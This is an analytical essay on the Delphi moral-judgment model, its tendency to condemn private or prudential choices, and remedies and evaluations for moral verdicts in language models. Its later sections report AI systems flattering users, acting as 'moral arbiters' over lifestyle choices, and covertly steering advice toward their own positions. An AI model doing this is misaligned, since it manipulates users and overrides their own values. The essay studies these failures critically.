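Delphi could also have condemned private choices that no worker had condemned. Suppose the training data included the judgment that it's bad to serve people food they are allergic to. That wrongs someone else, but a model that associates allergies and drinks with the word "bad" might also call it bad to drink something you are allergic to yourself. This example is hypothetical, but Jiang and colleagues report mistakes of this type. Delphi called telling someone to "break a leg" rude and being "all eyes and ears" bad, apparently because it took the idioms literally.

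The best evidence comes from *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, which tested Delphi on 16 short descriptions of behavior that is odd but not immoral, such as a man covering his chicken Caesar salad with ketchup. Psychologists had already asked 330 people aged 18 to 40 to rate how wrong these behaviors were, and the average rating was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi judged 11 of the 16 to be wrong and none to be discretionary. The paper concluded that Delphi could not separate morality from personal taste.

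That looks like overgeneralization, but some of the 11 verdicts may accurately predict what a crowdworker would have written. The 330 people were rating moral wrongness, while Delphi's bad class came largely from a scale on which −1 could mean merely "frowned upon," and many people would frown on putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. If those predictions are accurate, the fault lies in the labels rather than in how Delphi generalized from them.

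In the same study, Delphi's answers to questionnaires about general principles favored personal rights and freedoms over community and religious purity. People with that outlook usually excuse acts that are disgusting but harmless. Yet Delphi condemned the acts in all five such stories, including one about a family who eat their dog after a car kills it. If Delphi had learned a principle of personal freedom, it didn't apply that principle here. The unpleasant details may have prompted its answers instead, although some of the crowdworkers might have condemned the family too.

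### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test whether people sincerely moralize these choices by asking new workers to judge acts instead of writing rules. They would say whether each act is wrong, unwise or the person's own business, and whether it would still be wrong if everyone accepted it. If most called drinking the soy milk unwise but not wrong, sincere moralization would be a poor explanation for Delphi's verdict.

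To measure the effect of the prompts, researchers could present the same habit to different workers as a confession, a quarrel or a neutral sentence, and give some of them the option of answering that no rule is needed. An easier test would use existing data. Social Chemistry records the source of each situation, so anyone could check whether rules about sleep or spending are harsher for situations from Confessions than for those from ROCStories. Subject matter would complicate the comparison, since people tend to confess their worse habits.

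Overgeneralization is the easiest explanation to check for a particular verdict. Someone with access to the Norm Bank could search it for drinks and allergies. If workers had labeled similar self-regarding acts as bad, Delphi was repeating their judgments. If the only similar labels concerned harm to other people, Delphi probably applied them too broadly. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether the verdict depended on them, but would take much more work.

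### What the workers cannot tell us about Americans

Delphi's training judgments came from Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States but weren't chosen to represent it. Jiang and colleagues' claim that Delphi mainly reflects the moral outlook of the United States in the 21st century is therefore too broad. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, American workers on Mechanical Turk tend to be younger and more educated than the population, have lower incomes, and are more likely to be white. They also lean toward the Democrats. Talat and colleagues argue that a model like Delphi can at best mimic the particular people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Workers supplied the Social Chemistry data between November 2019 and May 2020.

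The workers' politics and religion could matter a great deal for judgments about drinking, gambling or sex, but the data include little information about either. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a later dataset of moral judgments about chatbot replies, asked its workers for their political leaning and had them fill in a moral questionnaire. According to the paper, Social Chemistry, ETHICS, Scruples and Moral Stories lack this information. Forbes and colleagues could only guess at workers' politics from how each worker's state had voted.

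Social Chemistry 101 compared workers' backgrounds with their answers on the 400 rules that had 50 annotators each. Only education had a significant link with the moral scores, and it was tiny. This doesn't show that Americans of different backgrounds agree about private choices, because the workers were reporting the judgment expressed in each rule, not their own.

Workers struggled to say what other people think of the same 400 rules. They estimated what share would agree with each rule, choosing from five ranges. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* measured how closely their estimates matched one another and got −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure may exaggerate the disagreement, since this measure can be low when most rules get similar estimates. Still, it doesn't support treating each worker as a reliable reporter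 of American opinion.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) credits the Norm Bank with making its "demographic imprint" visible. Readers can see the group totals, but the public version of Social Chemistry omits the workers' demographics, so they can't tell what sort of person wrote a harsh rule about laziness.

Treating the norms as distinctively American would also be a mistake. For *Histoires Morales* (2025), a French version of Moral Stories, four French annotators checked 500 norms and found that 98% suited French values. They disagreed more about the actions labeled immoral, rejecting the label for 4.2% and splitting evenly on another 7.2%. Four people are too few to represent France, and the 98% figure may hide differences over private choices, because annotators almost anywhere would agree with most of a dataset made up mainly of rules about lying,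 stealing and helping friends.

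## Whether Delphi's answers report opinion or tell people how to live

Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi only described what people believe. Talat and colleagues reply that its answers prescribed how people should behave, whatever its makers intended. A user who typed in a private habit and got back "It's wrong" could reasonably have felt told off, even if Delphi's crowdworkers had been perfectly representative of Americans.

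### The comparison with opinion surveys

Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and publishes the most common answers by country or region. The social scientists who run it don't endorse those answers. If they report that most people in some country disapprove of divorce, they aren't telling anyone there to stay married. Jiang and colleagues want readers to take Delphi's outputs the same way. They don't argue that people *should* follow the majority view, and the outputs alone don't show it.

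They also claim that people can describe common moral beliefs without changing their audience's beliefs. That is harder to accept, partly because of research they themselves cite. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, found that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. An accurate description of a norm can therefore strengthen it. The World Values Survey can have the same effect, so this doesn't weaken the comparison.

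The researchers sometimes went beyond describing opinion. They chose some of the training data to reduce racism and sexism, and they tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, counting every disagreement as bias. They acknowledge that this shuts out the opinions of people who support slavery. Few readers will object, but a polling company that corrected its results this way would no longer be just measuring opinion. Jiang and colleagues describe no such correction for diet, rest or spending, so the defense that Delphi only describes opinion should be strongest for private choices.

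### The argument that every verdict prescribes

Talat and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the Norm Bank could be a representative collection of moral judgments. It might then be useful for studying what people believe, though researchers would have to show that it works as well as surveys or experiments. But Delphi's makers used it to generate new judgments. A moral judgment ranks some states of the world above others, so in the critics' view "the very act of providing ethical judgments—regardless of context—is normative."

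"Regardless of context" goes too far. An interpreter who translates a grandmother's remark that gambling is a sin is only reporting her moral judgment. Delphi's "It's bad" would also have been a report if users had understood it as a guess at what a crowdworker would write. The dispute therefore depends on whether they had good reason to understand it that way.

The researchers who built Delphi classed "abandoning babies is bad" as a prescriptive statement, and Delphi's answers had the same form. Their descriptions of the project also suggested that Delphi did more than report opinion. They called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook," and Talat and colleagues remark that descriptive models don't need textbooks. AI2's December 2021 newsletter introduced Delphi as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes."

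Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments, because nobody can check the result and the majority may be badly wrong. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess came very close, but a scale could confirm it. Their example of a majority being wrong is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. Societies have dropped such views, including support for slavery, because people argued against them. The critics call a model built from existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

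Someone who asked Delphi about a private habit, such as drinking soy milk despite an allergy, could respond to its disapproval only by rewording the question. If a neighbor disapproved, they could ask why, explain that the allergy is mild, or tell the neighbor to mind their own business.

Jiang and colleagues answer a related objection, that conflicting judgments can't produce a consistent moral theory. They point out that philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles. The reply is good but limited, because philosophers do that work by arguing, and Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way these theories require. A survey doesn't replace debate either, but it gives the people debating some facts to use, and Delphi could have done the same if its answers had contained enough information.

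### Whether "It's bad" is an accurate report

If we read Delphi's verdict on the soy milk as a report of opinion, it could mean that people would call the drink bad for someone with the allergy, which is almost certainly true. It could also mean that people consider drinking it immoral, but the training data don't support that reading, because many of the crowdworkers' rules were advice.

The survey comparison assumes that Delphi's answers report opinion, since Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a model of moral beliefs. It also assumes that the people behind both datasets were giving their own moral views. The World Values Survey asks for those views, but Social Chemistry's workers chose the score that matched a rule's wording, whether or not they agreed with the rule.

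Delphi also answered questions that nobody had put to the workers. Nautilus gives the example "beat up an ocelot for toys," which Delphi called wrong. A prediction can still report opinion, as an election forecast does, but forecasters normally publish a margin of error. Delphi gave users equally unqualified answers whether the workers had judged hundreds of similar acts or none.

### How pollsters report opinion on gambling

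No Delphi output on gambling is on record, but polling on it shows what a full report on a private choice looks like. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans are less likely than people in many other countries to see*, 29% of US adults consider gambling morally wrong, 20% consider it morally acceptable, and half say it is not a moral issue. The article also gives the number of people surveyed (3,605), the survey dates (March 24 to 30, 2025) and the answer choices.

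A one-line verdict would leave out most of the differences in people's opinions. Of the people Pew surveyed who saw gambling as a moral issue, 59% called it wrong. A system that gave only the majority view of that group would answer "It's wrong," although seven in ten Americans don't think so.

The answers a poll offers greatly affect its results. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 57% of Americans found gambling morally acceptable in May 2026, against Pew's 20%. Gallup asks only whether a behavior is acceptable or wrong, so people who see no moral issue presumably tend to pick "acceptable." A change of opinion can't explain the gap, because Gallup's figure had fallen by at least six points since 2025, when the two polls would have been even further apart.

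Readers of both polls can work this out from the questions the pollsters publish, but they couldn't from "gambling is acceptable" or "gambling is wrong" alone.

Pew Research Center also found that 23% of White American adults object to gambling on moral grounds, compared with 37% of Black, 38% of Hispanic and 45% of Asian adults. Americans who pray daily object more often than those who pray less (37% against 23%). Because 89% of Social Chemistry's workers were White, even a perfect summary of their opinions might well have understated American disapproval of gambling. Opinion varies even more between countries. Pew's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that majorities in 10 of 25 countries call gambling wrong, including 89% of Indonesians, while majorities in another 10 call it acceptable or not a moral issue.

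Delphi's website displayed a line with each answer, quoted in Nautilus, that described the responses as "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers." This helped users see whose opinions the answers were based on, though "survey" only loosely describes paying people to write rules. The line didn't give percentages or indicate whether the workers had disagreed. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues listed as an open question whether machines could learn to give a range of moral opinions instead of a single one.

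People who already know what Delphi's answers summarize can read a bare "It's wrong" as a report of opinion. Unlike the researchers, most visitors to the website didn't know this.

### Do people adopt an AI system's moral verdicts?

The dispute would matter much less if users had ignored Delphi. The experiments on whether such answers influence people used chatbots rather than Delphi, and they mostly concern harm to others.

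The first well-known study of this kind appeared soon after ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed Americans an answer from the chatbot about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it toward one person. In the other, someone can save them by pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it. The researchers recruited 1,851 people and analyzed responses from the 767 who correctly identified both the advice and its source.

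In the bridge version, 63% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when ChatGPT had advised it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT had advised against it. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, while only 67% thought this was true of the other participants.

Unlike Delphi, which answered with a short phrase, ChatGPT gave reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the reasons mattered. They reran the bridge version with 1,269 people, deleting the argument from half of the transcripts and attributing half to an unnamed "moral advisor." The table shows how many people then judged it right to push.

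| Source of advice | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Including an argument made no significant difference. This is the closest evidence on a verdict like Delphi's, and it suggests that a short, unexplained answer can be as influential as a reasoned one. But every group received advice, so the 54-point gap for ChatGPT without an argument compares people given opposite recommendations and doesn't show how far either recommendation moved them from what they would have thought anyway. Both experiments also excluded people who hadn't registered the advice, which probably makes the advice look more influential than it would be for users who skim.

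Krügel and colleagues suspect that people take advice because it gives them an easy way out of a painful dilemma. If so, Delphi may have had less influence on private choices, since hardly anyone finds a choice about soy milk painful. Someone deciding whether to take a day off might be torn, though.

Ikeda (2024) studied decisions closer to prudential choices in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, and it affected some decisions outside morality. But it had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately, so a verdict about spending or saving might influence people in only one direction.

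Newer experiments have tested longer conversations. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from fixed moral rules and the other from the best overall outcome. Afterward, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot leaned more toward rules than the other group by 0.90 standard deviations, and the other group leaned more toward outcomes by 0.98. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

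A second experiment with 274 people included a group that had no chatbot. Compared with that group, people who had the rule-based chatbot leaned more toward rules by 0.77 standard deviations, and people who had the other chatbot leaned more toward outcomes by 0.67.

Lyu and colleagues then asked people about 11 new policies, some of which concern what adults may do with their own bodies. The chatbots hadn't discussed any policies. The stronger leaning toward rules was associated with less support for legalizing prostitution and assisted dying, but also with less support for compulsory vaccination and organ donation. People seem to have become warier of change in general rather than keener to restrict private life.

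Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had a chatbot push 53 people toward stricter or more lenient views of specific acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. On a nine-point scale of immorality, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after a push toward strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 after a push toward leniency. They reported these effects as 1.58 and 0.74 standard deviations. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

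The sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the figures for strictness. The chatbot also moved low ratings up and high ratings down, which is how extreme ratings tend to drift by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation. Their comparison with neutral conversations is weak evidence against it, because ratings in those conversations started near the middle of the scale.

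Some AI systems influence people by approving of them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in which flattering answers made users more convinced that they were in the right. When they discussed a real conflict from their own lives, they rated their own conduct about one point higher than users of a less flattering system did, and they became less willing to make amends. A model that never condemned anything would also be risky, at least where other people are involved.

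People don't accept every verdict, however. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that willingness to act on an AI verdict depended on people's existing moral beliefs and on how positively they felt about AI. A Mormon who avoids coffee, for example, might accept Delphi's verdict on it more readily than one who drinks it. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most of the evidence in this field comes from single laboratory sessions with a single dilemma.

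These results make it hard to claim that a moral verdict only informs people. They don't prove that Delphi was prescriptive, since a published poll can also change minds. A better test would be to show some people a bare "It's wrong" about gambling and others Pew's three percentages, and compare their opinions. If the bare verdict made people much more disapproving than the percentages did, leaving out the percentages would do real harm.

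### The risks of using such a model as an adviser

It was hard to get people to heed the researchers' warning against taking ethical advice from Delphi, because the system would answer any moral question, and a more reliable successor would be more tempting to consult. Reluctance to take moral advice from AI can fade quickly. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 642 people about everyday dilemmas from a newspaper ethics column. Those who hadn't seen any advice preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. The figure was 53.2% among those who read GPT-4's advice beside the columnist's, and 46.3% when the researchers hid who had written which. The experiment did not measure whether people changed their minds.

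A trained model also stays the same while opinions change. Pew found that the share of Americans who call gambling immoral rose from 24% in 2013 to 29% in 2025. Delphi would have kept giving the answers of workers from 2019 and 2020 until somebody retrained it. If enough people mistook those answers for the current consensus, they might repeat them to each other and slow down a change in opinion. People with unusual but harmless habits would have the most to lose, because Delphi would present the majority's view of how to live to them as settled fact.

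A machine adviser can be useful because it isn't affected by tiredness or by pressure from a boss or friends, so it might make someone stop and think before a choice they would regret. Kanygina's diabetic, Linda, could have used a reminder before she reached for the cake. But she would need to know that the concern was her blood sugar, and she couldn't learn that from the answer "It's bad."

She would also have nobody to hold responsible if the answer were wrong. A doctor who tells a pregnant patient to give up coffee can explain the evidence, and the patient can complain if the advice is poor. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's verdicts came from no one in particular. The crowdworkers could answer for the judgments they wrote, but they didn't control or know about the new ones Delphi generated from them.

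## Ways to keep a moral model from condemning private choices

Researchers have tried several ways of improving Delphi's answers, but mostly to fix other faults, such as racist verdicts or its approval of genocide that creates jobs. To see which of these remedies would also help with private choices, suppose someone types in "staying in bed all day," and the original Delphi returns −1 and "It's bad." This output is invented, as are the other answers about staying in bed that illustrate each remedy.

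### Retraining on corrected answers

Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi as Delphi+, adding 78,131 queries from the public demo to the training data, with about 200,000 answers that annotators had checked. They picked frequent queries and looked especially for ones that mentioned people's identities. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion or nationality. That leaves roughly 19,000 general queries, or more if the groups overlap, some of which may have been about sleep or food.

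The main test was an updated version of the test on social groups and human rights, with 8,094 statements. The overall error rate fell from 1.30% to 0.68% (about 105 errors to 55), though it rose from 0.22% to 0.44% for religious groups. The statements cover a right to rest and leisure, so the test could detect a model that denied this right to poor people, but not one that labeled a day in bed lazy.

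Delphi+ did as well as Delphi on the Norm Bank's own examples, which is good for a project about social bias but slightly discouraging for private choices. A model that stopped moralizing would lose points wherever the Norm Bank labels a choice as bad when it only calls for advice, and Delphi+ lost none overall.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* reports that by version 1.0.4, the public website's answer to "Aborting a baby" had changed from "It's murder" to "It's acceptable." The updates could evidently reverse a verdict on a much-discussed subject, but the same version still judged it wrong to put ketchup on a Caesar salad. It isn't clear whether version 1.0.4 was running Delphi+.

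Delphi+'s judgment of a day in bed would depend on who checked the original answer. If two annotators left "It's bad" alone and a third changed it to "It's up to you," the researchers would have kept both answers in the training data, and Delphi+ would probably still have favored "It's bad." Correcting answers this way might work better if researchers searched the queries for words about sleep, food and money, as they did for gender and race, and asked annotators to distinguish unwise choices from wrong ones.

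### Asking for missing facts

ClarifyDelphi, which Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2023, asks a question about the situation instead of judging it immediately. Its developers trained it using reinforcement learning with "defeasibility rewards." A judgment is defeasible if new information can overturn it, so the aim is to reward questions whose answers could change the verdict, such as "Are you supposed to be at work?" in the case of the day in bed.

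Asking follow-up questions could help with many private choices, because Delphi's inputs were so short. But if the person replies that it is a free Saturday and they just feel lazy, no further fact excuses them, so the verdict depends on how the underlying model judges laziness. A question like "Are you ill?" even suggests that a healthy person would need an excuse. In the soy milk case, asking how severe the allergy is would improve the health advice but wouldn't settle whether the choice is a moral matter.

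Researchers rarely test whether a language model can tell when it needs more information. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only three that did. They call ClarifyDelphi the clearest example. Most tests allow a single reply to a fixed scenario, so the model cannot ask a question before judging.

### Adding explicit moral rules

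The hybrid system in the journal version of the Delphi work combines Delphi's judgments with written rules. Jiang and colleagues describe four steps:

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the situation, and a parser splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child."
2. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Meanwhile COMET, a model of common-sense inference, generates likely motives and consequences, and a program searches these for words connected with the moral rules. The rules then yield judgments of their own.
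3. The program links any judgments that contradict each other.
4. An optimizer drops judgments to resolve the contradictions, and a majority of the remaining ones decides the verdict.

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who set out to describe the morality that most thoughtful people already use. Jiang and colleagues implemented ten of his principles, including rules against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. They say that they aren't endorsing Gert and that other rules would work too.

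A rule against causing pain could lead to more condemnation of private choices. Gert's theory limits morality to behavior that affects other people, but Jiang and colleagues word the rule as "do not cause pain" and describe no check on whose pain it is. COMET would probably infer that someone allergic to soy who drinks soy milk ends up feeling ill, and the rule could then condemn a choice that Delphi already condemns. Limiting the rule to other people's pain would avoid this, if the program could reliably work out who gets hurt.

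The rules also could not easily overturn a bad verdict from Delphi. The optimizer adds up the weights of the judgments it keeps, plus one point for each contradictory pair in which it drops at least one judgment. Delphi's judgment of the original situation has a weight of 3, and each rule's judgment a weight of 1. Suppose four rule judgments contradict Delphi's and there are no other conflicts. Dropping Delphi's judgment scores 8 (four for the rules and four for the resolved pairs), while keeping it scores at most 7. With three rule judgments, both options score 6. Overturning Delphi's judgment therefore takes at least four rule judgments, and more if Delphi judges the paraphrases the same way, because its judgments of those also have a weight of 3.

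A day in bed involves no killing, pain or deception, so it would probably be neutral under the rules, but there might be too few rules to remove Delphi's "bad" judgment. If the person had phoned in sick while healthy, the rule against deceiving should apply, and most people would agree with it.

Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of difficult user queries and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The difficult queries were strongly morally charged, so the gain is weak evidence that judgments about meals or sleep improved. The scoring again merged "good" with "discretionary."

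The system's greatest advantage for private choices may be that people can trace its verdicts to the rules behind them. Someone who saw that "bad" came from the rule about pain could reasonably read it as a health warning. People could also change the rules, and Jiang and colleagues mention adapting them to personal moral preferences.

### Showing several values or opinions

A model can also present the considerations on each side instead of one verdict. Jiang and colleagues hope future systems will be pluralistic, and they cite the Value Kaleidoscope project (Sorensen et al., 2024), which works with values, rights and duties, as an example. Asked about a day in bed, such a model might list the value of rest, the right to spend free time as one likes, and a duty to anyone expecting help.

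A list of values would tell the person much more than "It's bad," and they could ignore whatever didn't apply. But a list can also be moralizing. It would probably include hard work, and someone who only wanted to know whether lying down for so long is bad for the back would get four moral considerations about how they spent their Saturday.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* discusses another option, predicting how opinions are distributed, but doubts that this would tell a machine how to act. In one large survey, most people preferred that a self-driving car run over business executives rather than homeless people, and the paper says that nobody should program a car that way. The objection is weaker for private choices, where a person reads the figures and then makes the decision. Someone worried about what others think of a day in bed, for example, would find it useful to know that most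 people see nothing wrong with it. The figures would still mislead if respondents had to choose between "right" and "wrong."

### Letting the model say it isn't a moral question

A moral model could have a separate answer for choices that are a bad idea but have little to do with morality, such as drinking the soy milk. Delphi's discretionary class came close to this, but "up to the individual" also covers plainly moral choices, such as which of two good charities to support. The advice category that Delphi's developers left out could have supplied the first training examples for the separate answer.

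Jiang and colleagues included judgments about both moral norms and social conventions, citing moral psychologists who argue that no coherent distinction separates the two. If those psychologists are right, annotators couldn't apply the label "not a moral question" consistently to dress codes or table manners. But the soy milk raises a question about prudence, not convention, so the argument doesn't obviously apply to it. A model of what people believe also only needs to record which questions people consider moral, even if philosophers couldn't defend the distinction. Half of the Americans in Pew's poll said that gambling isn't a moral issue.

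Researchers would have to ask people about this separately, because agreement alone doesn't make a norm moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* points out that every moral agent might accept a code of prudence without that making prudence part of morality. A moral norm also needs something more, such as impartiality or a role in helping people live together. Nearly everyone would advise against the soy milk, so counting how many people disapprove would make it look like a clear moral case.

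Some recent tests still leave the option out. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) used scenarios from the Norm Bank and told models to respond only with "It's good," "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable." In the soy milk example, a model that knows about allergies would have to either approve of drinking the milk or call it wrong.

A model given this option might say "that's your own business" too readily, just as people have often excused domestic violence as a private matter. A parent who stays in bed all day while a toddler goes unfed is doing something wrong. A sensible answer about staying in bed would therefore say that it isn't a moral question unless somebody is relying on you.

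### What current language models do

General-purpose chatbots aren't limited to three classes, and they can explain what kind of "should" they mean. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide indirect evidence about whether they moralize, but none of them asked a model to sort private choices that are wrong from those that are merely unwise, unusual or personal.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a group of real conversations in which an AI acted as a "moral arbiter" on spending, substance use, dating, gaming and other lifestyle matters. Over anywhere from about ten exchanges to more than 200, the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do. Users kept asking whether something was okay, and they often accepted the AI's description of their habits as virtuous or pathological. The paper does not establish that such conversations are common.

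Training a model to stop volunteering verdicts wouldn't be enough, because many of these users wanted one. *Who's in Charge?* criticizes the AI for not directing people back to their own values. Someone who asks whether it was okay to stay in bed all day might get more from being asked "What did you want to do with the day?" than from a yes or no.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) describes nearly the opposite tendency. It suggests that safety training encourages models to validate users, hedge and avoid harm by default, and cites research in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict. Such a model would be unlikely to criticize anyone for sleeping late. But it might be just as lenient about standing up a friend, in which case its leniency wouldn't show that it could tell a private choice from a moral one.

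Current models also condemn some harmless acts. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on stories about harmless taboo acts, the type of story in which Delphi condemned every act. The models judged much as people do, though slightly more leniently. Their judgments of wrongness depended on how bothersome an act seemed, not how harmful. They could therefore condemn a disgusting private habit for much the same reason people do.

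In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned such acts but often helped with them when asked directly. It always refused in a comparison case where the intent was openly malicious. The paper treats this gap between judgment and action as a failing, but it may be an advantage for harmless private acts. Mill thought we could disapprove of a man's foolish habits without trying to stop him, and a chatbot does roughly the same when it objects to a meal but still provides the recipe.

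A chatbot can push people in one direction without ever using the word "wrong". *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, on subjects including public policy, moral dilemmas, software engineering and everyday social conventions. All six could argue either side at close to full strength with almost no trace of their own position, but when they gave advice, they covertly steered it toward that position. If the same happens with private choices, a chatbot that leans against idleness could fill its advice about a free Saturday with reasons not to spend it resting.

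*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained linear probes on open-weight models, one for each of six moral themes, such as care and fairness. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction in a model's internal activity corresponding to a concept. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and this overlap was specific to morality when compared with matched non-moral concepts. This suggests the models have something like a general notion of morality. Researchers could run the same probes on health warnings and matters of taste to see whether models represent private choices, such as spending a day in bed, as moral matters.

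A model's close overall agreement with people can hide harsh judgments of particular acts. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a comparison of two models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people who rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A model could correctly rank staying in bed as less bad than theft and still judge staying in bed much too severely.

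An older study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), did include two of the kinds that Delphi mixed together, moral offenses (such as punching a boy in the face) and breaches of convention (such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral). People rated GPT-4's explanations above human ones for both, and by a wider margin for the moral offenses. But this preference doesn't show that GPT-4 could tell the two kinds apart.

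### Testing more than verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should change what they test. All but one of the 69 papers in their survey asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the results with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' labels. Since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues think there is often no correct answer to match. They would ask instead whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it:

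- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- justifies them with adequate reasons,
- treats morally similar situations consistently, and
- makes only reasonable mistakes.

Under this approach, the verdict "It's bad" on the day in bed wouldn't pass just because a crowdworker had written the same thing. The model would have to give a reason, and "you'll sleep badly tonight" is a very different reason from "you're wasting your life." Snoswell and colleagues add that the stated reason should be the one that led to the verdict, which none of the papers they surveyed checked.

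They also want models that users can steer toward their own moral outlook, within reasonable limits. A Mormon could ask the model to judge coffee drinking by Mormon standards, and other people could tell it not to judge coffee drinking at all. Only 13 of the papers tested anything like this. Tests of reasoning have advanced further. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes MoReBench, which uses 23,018 criteria written by experts to assess how models reason about 1,000 scenarios.

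Snoswell and colleagues' other main proposal is to stop telling models which facts are morally relevant. Nearly all the scenarios in the survey already had these facts picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. They would prefer long, unedited records of what happened, in which the model has to identify the moral issue itself.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, took a step in this direction with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. The prompt asked each model to name the morally relevant features of a story, assign them weights totaling 100, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. In each of two experiments, almost 600 people then compared pairs of answers, some written by models and some by humans.

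With 12 published stories, four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the human answers did. With 12 new stories that buried those features among irrelevant details, no model did better and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score corresponds to winning about 41% of its comparisons with the human answer, Gemini's to 45% and DeepSeek's to 47%. These gaps are modest. The researchers had also chosen the best human answer to each story from several.

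In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model that beat the human answers at identifying missing information. But the prompt had specifically asked for missing information, so the result doesn't show that Gemini would identify a missing detail unprompted, such as whether the person in bed had a job to go to.

The stories were about dealings between people, and a model lost comparisons mainly by missing something important. With private choices, the greater danger is that it finds a moral problem where there isn't one. To measure this, researchers could add stories with nothing moral at stake, such as one in which a man with no commitments spends Saturday in bed, orders noodles and loses $10 of his own money on a football match. Snoswell and colleagues take ethics to cover the things a person could fairly feel guilty about, or be blamed for, not doing. By that standard, the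 model should list no morally relevant features for this story, and any it did list would count as moralizing. A second version, in which the $10 belonged to his roommate, would catch models that had merely learned to list nothing.
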